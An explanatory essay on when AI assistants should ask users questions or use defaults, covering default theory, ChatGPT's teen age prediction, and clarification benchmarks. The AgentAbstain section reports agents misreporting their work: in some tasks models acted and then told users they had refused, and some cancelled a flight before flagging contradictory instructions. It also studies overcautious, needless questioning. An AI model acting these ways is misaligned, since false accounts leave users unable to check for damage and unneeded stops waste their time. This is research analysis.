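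For example, suppose that changing the rate takes between 15 and 105 minutes, depending on the month, and that each month at the wrong rate is as bad as losing 15 minutes. An employee with β = 1 changes the rate in the first month when it would take less than about 67 minutes. They lose 52 minutes on average, counting both the change and the wait. An employee with β = 0.3 waits for a month when it would take less than about 32 minutes. This delays the change by four and a half months on average, and they lose 90 minutes in total. Under a required choice, neither employee can wait for a month when the change is quick, so both lose 60 minutes on average, which is better for the procrastinator and slightly worse for the other employee.

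Whoever sets the default knows how much *s* varies among employees but not which rate suits each person. Carroll and colleagues show that the best policy depends on this variation and on β:

| | Employees want similar rates | Employees want very different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Little procrastination | Default in the middle | Default towards one end |
| Strong procrastination | Required choice, unless they want nearly the same rate | Required choice |

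If procrastination is severe enough, a required choice is best however similar the employees are.

A default towards one end can be better than one in the middle, even though it suits fewer people. It is so wrong for people at the other end that they change it immediately, while those who want something close to it can wait for a convenient time.

The model assumes that employees know which savings rate suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true, but that many people choose investments badly and would be better served by a well-chosen default. They suggest requiring employees to choose a savings rate while giving them a default investment. Similarly, an assistant setting up a website could require the owner to set a monthly budget, but the assistant could choose the type of server.

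An assistant can also use different defaults for different users, which an employer may be reluctant to do for legal reasons. The same model then applies to each group of users the assistant can't tell apart. If the assistant's memory accurately narrows the range of what a user might want, a default in the middle of that range becomes more attractive.

Procrastination matters mainly for lasting settings, such as whether an assistant keeps a record of conversations. A user who dislikes the result of a single request will usually correct it immediately or let it go.

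### When the average suits nobody

Carroll and colleagues assume that people's ideal savings rates are spread evenly over a range, so a default in the middle suits at least some of them. But sometimes people want one extreme or the other. Suppose an assistant writes a weekly news briefing, and half its users want one paragraph while the other half want ten pages. A default set at the average, about five pages, would give none of them the length they want.

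Suppose that over a year, a five-page briefing is as bad for each user as losing four minutes, and a briefing at the wrong extreme of length is as bad as losing ten. Finding and changing the setting takes five minutes, and answering a question about length takes one.

| Arrangement | Users who change the setting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five pages by default | 0 | 400 minutes |
| One paragraph by default | 50 | 250 minutes |
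| The assistant asks everyone | 0 | 100 minutes |

The five-page default has the largest total loss because it is just tolerable enough that no user changes it. If the question took each user five minutes, asking would be the worst arrangement, with a loss of 500 minutes, and the assistant should pick one of the extremes.

### Working out what the majority wants

To set a majority default, a developer needs to know what most users would choose, but those choices may depend on the current default. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck suggest a partial solution in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They assume that a default can pull people towards itself but never pushes them away. If so, people who reject a default reveal what they want, but people who accept it may not want it.

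In the HIV trial in San Francisco, 38% of patients asked for a test when the default was no test, and 34% refused one when the default was a test. The remaining 28% would apparently go along with either default. Among the 72% with a firm preference, about 53% wanted the test. But the share of all patients who wanted it could be anywhere from 38% to 66%, depending on what the other 28% would prefer. The trial therefore can't establish which default the majority wants without a further assumption, such as that the 28% would split the same way as the rest.

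Goldin and Reck argue in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022) that the best policy depends on why people keep defaults. Someone may keep a default because changing it really is more trouble than it is worth, or because they are making a mistake, such as procrastinating. If the trouble is real, the best default tends to be the one that the fewest people need to reject. If people are making a mistake, it is better to push them into choosing for themselves. Both explanations can fit the same choices, so data on how many people keep a default can't settle which policy is better. Carroll and colleagues settle the question by assuming that the extra weight procrastinators give to the present is a mistake.

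### Choosing the option with the smallest regret

A developer may not know how common a preference is but still know that one mistake would be much worse than another. The developer can then use *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and that doesn't require probabilities. An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same situation. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

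Suppose an assistant is booking a flight to a meeting whose date might change, and it can't reach the user. A fixed ticket costs $200, but if the meeting moves, the user will need another for $300. A flexible ticket costs $280 and can be changed if the meeting moves. If the assistant waits until the date is certain, a ticket will cost $400 for the original date or $300 for a new one.

| Option | Total price if the date stays | Total price if it moves | Largest regret |
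|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket | $200 | $500 | $220 |
| Flexible ticket | $280 | $280 | $80 |
| Wait | $400 | $300 | $200 |

The largest regret for the fixed ticket is $220, because the user pays $500 instead of $280 if the meeting moves. The flexible ticket is the minimax-regret choice because it is never more than $80 worse than the best option. It is a protective default, like archiving email instead of deleting it. Waiting has a possible regret of $200, even though it looks cautious.

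If the assistant knew that the date had a 90% chance of staying the same, the fixed ticket would cost less on average, at $230, but minimax regret would still lead it to choose the flexible one. The rule ignores how likely each outcome is, so an assistant that always used it would often choose protection that users don't need. It is most useful when the probabilities are unknown, or when the worst mistake is so bad that the choice would be the same for any plausible probability.

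### How ChatGPT treats users who might be under 18

OpenAI uses a protective default for ChatGPT users when it is not confident about their age or has incomplete information. It will give these users the under-18 version and let adults prove their age, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Asking users their age wouldn't settle the matter, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie.

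A statistical model estimates whether each user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that it may use the general topics they discuss. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for some time.

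An adult misclassified as under 18 loses access to some material, including graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play. This could be a serious problem for a novelist but might not matter to someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets. Since August 2026, the under-18 version has been ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it also encourages users to take breaks and steers them towards a study mode if they seem to be avoiding their homework.

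When a new estimate moves someone out of the adult version, OpenAI emails them and prompts them to verify their age. They can do this at any time through Persona, a separate company, which may require a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users who started in the teen version may have more trouble, because verification isn't available for every account.

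Some adults object more to the age check than to the restrictions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The article also reports that adults who paid for ChatGPT had ended up in the teen version, but gives no figure.

OpenAI has published little about how often its age estimates are wrong. At the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) noted that the company had not said how accurate the system was in testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each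 week. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

There is no similar figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors. But ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and if about 900 million are adults, every 1% of those adults that OpenAI misclassifies is nine million people.

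Whether to accept many such mistakes depends on how much worse it is to miss a teenager than to restrict an adult. If it is 20 times as bad, the teen version is the better choice for anyone with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being under 18. Roughly one in ten weekly users is under 18, so a developer who accepted that 20-to-1 ratio and knew nothing else about a user should start them in the teen version, even though about nine in ten such users would be adults.

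OpenAI seems less cautious in practice than its stated policy. For its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews technology for families, created several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, locker combinations and starting puberty. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies.

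A week of testing on a few accounts can't show what share of teenagers the system misses, and the system might have reacted if the test had run longer. But when the user of a week-old account claims to be 13, the system surely has incomplete information. Someone who registers as an adult therefore appears to get the adult version by default, at least until the system has enough evidence that they are a minor.

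Geoffrey Fowler, who described the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving access. Strong checks for everyone would miss fewer teenagers, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age, even if they only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

A protective default also has to be safer than the alternative. Common Sense Media sent the same mental health prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Among the 201 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests,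 so ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused these changes. But the results are a good reason to test whether a default that looks cautious protects people before applying it to more of them.

### Whether a required choice is less paternalistic

Critics of protective defaults often call them *paternalistic*, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. The term fits the teen version fairly well when the user is a teenager. An adult misclassified as a teenager has a different complaint, because OpenAI restricts them mainly to protect other people. Whether that is fair depends on how much the restrictions burden the adult and how easily the adult can get them lifted.

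Carroll and colleagues call a required choice "still a type of paternalism", even though nobody else picks the answer. They note that it does not assume what the right answer is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some people would rather not choose, and that forcing them to do so overrides that preference. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". The New Rambler's *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject, gives the example of GPS navigation. Drivers who are happy to let it pick the route would not feel freer if it made them choose. The review also reports Sunstein's point that people face too many decisions to make an active choice about every one.

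Sunstein is right that requiring a choice isn't neutral, but some arrangements are still more intrusive than others. Users know when they have lost a minute to an unwanted question, whereas they may never find out that a default doesn't suit them. According to the same review, Sunstein is somewhat reassured that people will reject a default if it is bad enough, but he concedes that defaults can do real harm.

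An easy compromise is to ask the user to choose but also offer a default, as in "Would you like an aisle seat or a window seat, or should I pick?" Sunstein accepts that asking people to choose leaves them free if they can take a default instead. A user who doesn't want to choose then has to read only one sentence.

For Sunstein, whether to ask or use a default depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how harmful mistakes are. This is close to comparing *c* with (1 − *p*)*L*. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), he favours defaults for complex and unfamiliar matters, where people may make choices that harm them. The case for active choosing is stronger when people understand the subject and their situations differ. This fits Carroll and colleagues' advice on saving and investing.

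Most people may want more say than they would get under this reasoning. Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", in which companies use past choices to predict what someone would want to buy. Most preferred to choose for themselves. Accuracy may not be their only concern, since people can learn what they like by choosing. Someone whose assistant always orders the same kind of novel may never discover that they enjoy another kind.

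### What a protective default should have to satisfy

A protective default is easiest to justify if the developer discloses it, users can easily change it, and it is no broader than the risk.

Users should be told about a default when it matters to them. OpenAI's email does this better than a help page alone would, and users can also look up their age category in their settings. Mentioning the default when it affects a response is also useful. If an assistant refuses to write a violent scene because the novelist asking for it might be 16, it should say so. Otherwise, the novelist may conclude that it refuses to write such scenes for anyone.

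How easy a default should be to change depends on what it protects against. If an assistant archives email to guard against accidental deletion, one instruction from the user should be enough to delete it. OpenAI can't let users leave the teen version that easily, because teenagers would leave too. It can still offer adults several ways to prove their age, so that someone who refuses to take a selfie can use an ID. It can also make verification available to every account it restricts, since the teen version is a rule rather than a default for an adult who has no way to leave it.

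The main weakness of ChatGPT for Teens as a default is that it changes many features at once. A 40-year-old placed in it may lose access to violent role play and also get reminders about homework. OpenAI could instead leave most features alone when it is unsure of a user's age and require proof of age only when someone requests restricted material. A novelist who wants that material would then have to verify their age, but someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet would not. This wouldn't work for risks that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot, because no single request reveals them. Protections against those risks would have to apply from the start, but some, such as a reminder to take a break, are only a small nuisance to an adult.

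## Whether current assistants ask at the right moments

The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of its judgement. An assistant can avoid wrong guesses by always asking, or avoid unnecessary questions by never asking, so a fair test has to penalize both errors. Researchers can do this by writing tasks in pairs. Suppose a user asks for a meeting room without saying how many people are coming. The assistant should book the room if only one is free and it is large, but it should ask if the free rooms seat four and twelve. An assistant that always asks or never asks will get one of the two tasks wrong, so it scores zero if the test counts only pairs in which both responses are right.

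*Ask, Relax, or Act?* used pairs like this, but gave the assistant a short list of well-defined possibilities. Two other benchmarks from 2026 are closer to real work. In one, the assistant has to find out which facts are missing, and in the other, it can do damage by acting too soon.

### Finding the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. An AI agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that are not in the records. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and knows that its first plan will count.

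In one task, the agent plans shared rides with two vehicles. The records allow vehicle 1 to return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that limit. Tang and colleagues call a fact like the second one a *twin*, because it looks like a decisive fact but doesn't change the best plan. An optimization program worked out which facts were decisive, so nobody had to judge whether a question was useful.

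| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information rather than weak planning. Each task has about three decisive facts, and missing one can ruin a plan. The researchers chose facts that would upset the obvious plan, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent's plans fail in ordinary use.

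The three models that asked regularly were only slightly better at finding decisive facts than at finding twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, they learned twins at least as often as decisive facts.

This is partly because Tang and colleagues judge questions with hindsight. Before asking, the agent can't know that vehicle 2's deadline is a harmless 10:40 rather than 9:30, so a question about it may be sensible. Howard's value of information averages over all the answers a question might receive, while Ask2Decide mostly considers only the true answer. Even an ideal agent would learn some twins, but it could do better than chance, for example by asking first about the vehicle whose planned route finishes latest.

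The operator also answers only questions about specific things, such as a particular vehicle. A general question such as "Is there anything unusual today?" gets no useful reply, because otherwise the agent could collect every fact at once. In a real depot, it would be an excellent first question. Ask2Decide therefore tests whether agents can work out what to ask about, and may underestimate how well they would do with a helpful dispatcher.

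The agent could revise a rejected plan up to twice. Tang and colleagues score plans from 0 for the best possible to 1 for an unworkable one. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, but revision still improved its average score from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. Trial and error can partly replace good questions when a bad plan does no harm, but not when people have already acted on the plan, for example when drivers have already left.

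### Stopping before it is too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents with access to tools hold back when they should. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one it should not. In the second, an instruction might omit a necessary detail, or two records might contradict each other. The agent passes that task only if it refuses or asks for clarification without first taking the action in question. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on the pairs, and one that behaves randomly has an expected score of at most 25%.

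The researchers tested 17 models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B;
- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7;
- from Google, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- from Chinese developers, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The table gives the share of pairs that some assistants got right, including their share in the two categories, out of eight, that are closest to underspecified requests.

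| Model | All categories | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 43.8% | 19.2% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once, so small differences within a category mean little. The overall pattern is clearer, with models passing an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should not have completed. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the second kind.

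The models were no more careful with tasks that could change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, than with tasks that only required a report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. Under the cost rule, they should have been more willing to ask when a mistake could do more harm.

Models sometimes acted before raising a problem with the request. When a user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have held back, models took the action and then told the user that they had refused or needed clarification. This is worse than an ordinary wrong guess because the user has no reason to check for damage.

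AgentAbstain only partly tests asking, because it scores a flat refusal as highly as a good question. Its results differ from those of *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly went wrong by intervening when they should have acted. The two tests used different models, and the second presented asking as an explicit option. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that assistants ask too little, and none of these scores can safely be applied to a newer model.

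### Telling a model to ask more

A simple remedy is to tell the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), using questions with several possible meanings. They counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions in conversations with a simulated user.

Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 usually answered straight away and made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly and made 0.88. The instruction reduced GPT-5.4's wrong assumptions to 0.28, but its repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation and the average conversation more than doubled in length. GPT-5.4 also gave slightly fewer correct answers. Sometimes it had worked out what the user meant but asked for confirmation anyway, or kept drawing finer distinctions within a point the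 user had already settled.

The same instruction worked better when the task was to draw a chart from a table, perhaps because a table limits what there is to ask about. The share of conversations with none of the three faults rose from 20% to 30%.

More specific instructions helped in every test. Dutta and colleagues used an AI coding tool to review 600 conversations and write guidance based on the mistakes it found. With this guidance, the share of faultless conversations on ambiguous questions rose from 32% to 39%. However, the researchers tested the guidance on the same kinds of task it was based on.

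### Why training can discourage questions

Developers commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare possible replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this puts questions at a disadvantage because raters see only the next reply. A question looks unfinished to them because its benefit comes later, so they may prefer an answer that looks complete even if it would suit only some users.

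They propose letting the conversation continue before anyone rates it. Suppose ten people ask which country has won the most football titles, and six mean soccer while four mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies six of them. If the assistant instead asks which sport they mean, each person replies, sees the next answer and judges whether it was what they wanted. If all ten get the right answer, the method ranks asking above answering directly, since it satisfied ten people rather than six. If only six do, the method ranks the direct answer higher because it took less of their time.

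Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with three small models and simulated raters, scoring answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched what different users expected. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it always answered directly. Training it to ask raised the score to 30.9 when the training used ratings of single replies, and to 36.5 when it used ratings of the longer conversation. The other two models improved by similar amounts. These results support the explanation but don't prove that it accounts for the behaviour of commercial assistants.

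The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. Its gains came from versions that asked about every question. When the Llama 2 version could choose, it asked about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3. Asking about the same share at random scored 23.4, and always asking scored 32.8. The model therefore chose only slightly better than chance and lost most of the benefit of always asking.

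### Looking several turns ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a language model simulates the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The training method scores the conversation on how well it achieves the user's goal and how engaging it is, subtracts a penalty for length, and averages the scores over repeated simulations. A question can score higher than other replies if it leads to a better document or prevents a long series of corrections.

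They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way for writing, coding and mathematics. The best version answered 16.5% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask more questions. It also used less text. As in the tests by Dutta and colleagues, the instructions alone led to some unnecessary questions.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with help from either the trained model or an ordinary one. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is better evidence than a score from a simulation. But the trained model also offered suggestions, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from its questions. Rewarding engagement is also risky, since a model could learn to seem interested by asking questions whose answers it doesn't need.

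### Estimating how many things a user might mean

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduces IntentSim, a method that needs no extra training. The model writes a clarifying question and makes up ten answers a user might give. A second model groups answers with the same meaning, and IntentSim measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

For example, the French translation of "There, on the trunk" depends on whether the trunk belongs to a car or is a large box. In the paper's example, 60% of the made-up answers referred to a car and 40% to a box, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. When the request was for how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the answers referred to awards won and 20% to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits, so an assistant that could ask only one question should ask about the trunk.

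Zhang and Choi tested whether models can pick the right requests to ask about by letting them ask about only a tenth. Choosing that tenth at random should capture about 10% of the improvement from asking about every request. Their selection method, IntentSim, captured 17% with GPT-3 on factual questions and 24% with a small Llama 2 model on judging how two sentences relate, but only 6% with the same Llama 2 model on factual questions.

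The benefit seems to have shrunk with better models. When Dutta and colleagues tried IntentSim with GPT-5.4, the share of faultless conversations changed by about two percentage points or less on each of three tests, and fell on two of them. Like other rules based on uncertainty alone, IntentSim ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it would treat the word "trunk" the same way in a casual message and in a shipping contract.

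### Rewarding a question for the answer it gets

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for what to ask and when. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. When the assistant asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request, but when it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year.

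To reward the second question more, CIGAsk compares the probability that a model assigns to the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises the probability from 30% to 60%, the gain is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, and CIGAsk adds 0.3 times this gain to the reward. It calculates the probabilities with a fixed copy of the model so that the standard doesn't shift as training changes the model.

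Another reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. For a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. People must first label the training examples as ambiguous or clear.

The table compares results for a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on questions about financial tables with those of the same model running ReAct without training. The final score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

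| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Training with neither reward | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |
| Reward for useful questions only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Reward for timing only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| CIGAsk (both) | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

ReAct's timing was worse than chance, since it was more likely to ask about a clear request than an ambiguous one. CIGAsk was much better, but a user might still find it annoying. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000, CIGAsk would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Although it would ask about only about a quarter of the clear questions, there are so many of them that about 60% of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

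Li and colleagues found that the trained model asked less often on ordinary trivia questions, 5.6% of the time on one set and 9.4% on another. They tested models of three to nine billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether much larger ones would gain as much. REVOIR does its calculation each time it replies, while CIGAsk does it during training.

### How simulated users flatter the results

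Nearly all these methods use a language model to simulate the user, which often makes asking look more rewarding than it would be with real people. In a study by Zhang, Knox and Choi, asking raised Llama 2's score from about 17 to 28 on ambiguous questions, but also from about 25 to 38 on unambiguous ones, which needed no clarification. They take this as a sign that asking can help a model find correct answers in general.

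A less encouraging explanation is that the simulated user knew the correct answer, which the researchers gave it so that it could reply consistently. They threw out replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have hinted at it. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they couldn't give such hints.

Dutta and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they used an ordinary simulated user, which sometimes gave hints or solved part of the task. Scores also depended on which model played the user. GPT-5.4 answered 63% of questions correctly when GPT-5 played the user, but only 45% when the weaker Phi-4 did. When the researchers restricted the user to a fixed list of preferences, both scores were about 62%.

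Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it (for example, "that won't work"), compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Real users may therefore leave an assistant to work out what went wrong.

At first, 33% of the agent's plans were unworkable with people and 48% with the simulated operator, possibly because people mentioned slightly more facts per reply. After revisions, 8% were unworkable with people and 6% with the simulated operator. So the simulation made the agent's first plans look worse than they were with people, and perhaps made its recovery look slightly better. For the main results on all 43 tasks, Tang and colleagues used a different simulated operator that left out the correcting fact about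 as often as people did.

Even the human participants had the missing facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, whereas a real dispatcher might forget a fact or not realize that the agent needs it.

### What Claude Code does in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions between real users and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

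Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of stops.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

The first and third reasons, about half the total, are closest to questions about what the user wants. The agent needs diagnostic results and passwords whatever the user prefers.

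People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these may have been necessary because Claude guessed when it should have asked. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through.

Claude stops to ask more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. This is plausible, but Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. A complex task also gives an agent more opportunities to ask, so even an agent that asked at random might ask more.

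Ask2Decide shows how misleading the rate of asking can be. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 3.3 questions per task on the easiest tasks and 11.2 on a group of much larger ones, which looks like the pattern in Claude Code. Yet on those larger tasks it learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins, so its questions were no better at finding the facts that mattered.

Anthropic could learn more by having Claude record, before each question, what it would have done without an answer. Suppose users choose that same option 95 times out of 100. The questions then prevent five mistakes per hundred, so they are worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 20 times as bad as an interruption. That may be true of a database migration but not of a variable name. The records would still leave out the times Claude guessed without asking. To find the mistakes among those guesses, Anthropic would have to show users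 a sample afterwards and ask which ones they would have wanted to decide themselves.

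## What questions and approval requests do to the people who answer them

Answering a question takes some of the user's time and gives the assistant a better idea of what they want, but it can also change how carefully the user reads what comes next. Approval requests can have a similar effect, since someone who has just approved forty harmless commands may not read the forty-first.

### Feeling understood and checking less

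Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how clarifying questions affect people's checking. Their 180 participants each dealt with three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a night in New York or arranging dinner for friends. A brief beside the chat listed three requirements for each decision. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions, and the recommendation followed their answers.

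Two of the three recommendations each participant received broke one of the requirements. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. If they wanted to install it themselves, the faulty reply recommended a lock that suited this plan but would take two weeks to arrive. Participants were told to compare each reply with the requirements, but not that some replies contained errors.

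| | No questions | Two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Faulty paragraphs left alone | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Errors named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Errors participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

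The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the probability is below 0.05.

The questions led people to read faster and accept more replies, but the evidence that they made people overlook errors is weaker. All three measures that concern the error itself point that way, but none of the differences is significant. People could also ask for changes because they disliked an option. They did so for 19% of replies from the assistant that asked nothing, which chose between options at random, and for 11% when the assistant asked. Some people in the group without questions may therefore have rejected a faulty reply for reasons unrelated to the error. A real assistant would usually guess better than at random, which might narrow the gap.

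Stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. The assistant asked them about two of the three parts of each decision. They accepted 60% of faulty replies when the error was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was in the third part. They named the error in 23% of cases when they had been asked about that part, and in 37% when they hadn't. Both differences are significant. People who answered no questions accepted 39% of faulty replies, which is close to 43%, so most of the extra acceptance seems to come from the parts the assistant had asked about.

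Participants who answered questions felt the assistant understood their needs better, rating this 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. They were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Neither their trust in the assistant nor how often they opened the sources behind a recommendation differed significantly.

### Why a question might make people careless

Zheng and colleagues draw their main explanation from research on *grounding*, the way people in conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to continue. After answering a question about installation, the user may feel that installation is settled. But the answer only settles who will install the lock, and the lock can still arrive too late.

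Another explanation is that the reply visibly fits what the user just said, so it looks carefully thought out. Zheng and colleagues call this *personalization* and think it probably works together with grounding. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always followed the answers it received. Having already thought about the options may also help people read faster, but it doesn't easily explain why they accept more errors on those topics.

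Researchers could separate the effects of grounding and personalization by giving an assistant the same preferences from memory instead of having it ask. If people still checked its output less, personalization alone would be enough to make them careless. In that case, assistants that remember their users, as more of them now do, might reduce checking even if they never ask questions.

Participants did not always act on the errors they noticed. They left the faulty paragraph alone in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected a problem. They gave these reports after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have believed they noticed more than they did.

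The experiment was easier than real life in that the replies were only about 200 words long and the requirements stayed on the screen. But participants had less reason to be careful, because they didn't have to live with the lock. Still, 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. In a pilot study, six of 21 people found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources.

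The cost rule should allow for this effect. Suppose one reply in ten contains an error that would waste an hour, and asking a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept that error. Each question then wastes about 47 extra seconds on average, which may be longer than the user takes to answer it. If only one reply in a hundred contains such an error, the average is less than five seconds. Questions are therefore safest when the assistant rarely makes other mistakes.

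### Approving nearly everything

A clarifying question makes the user think about what they want, but an approval request often needs only a click. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before actions such as running a command or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

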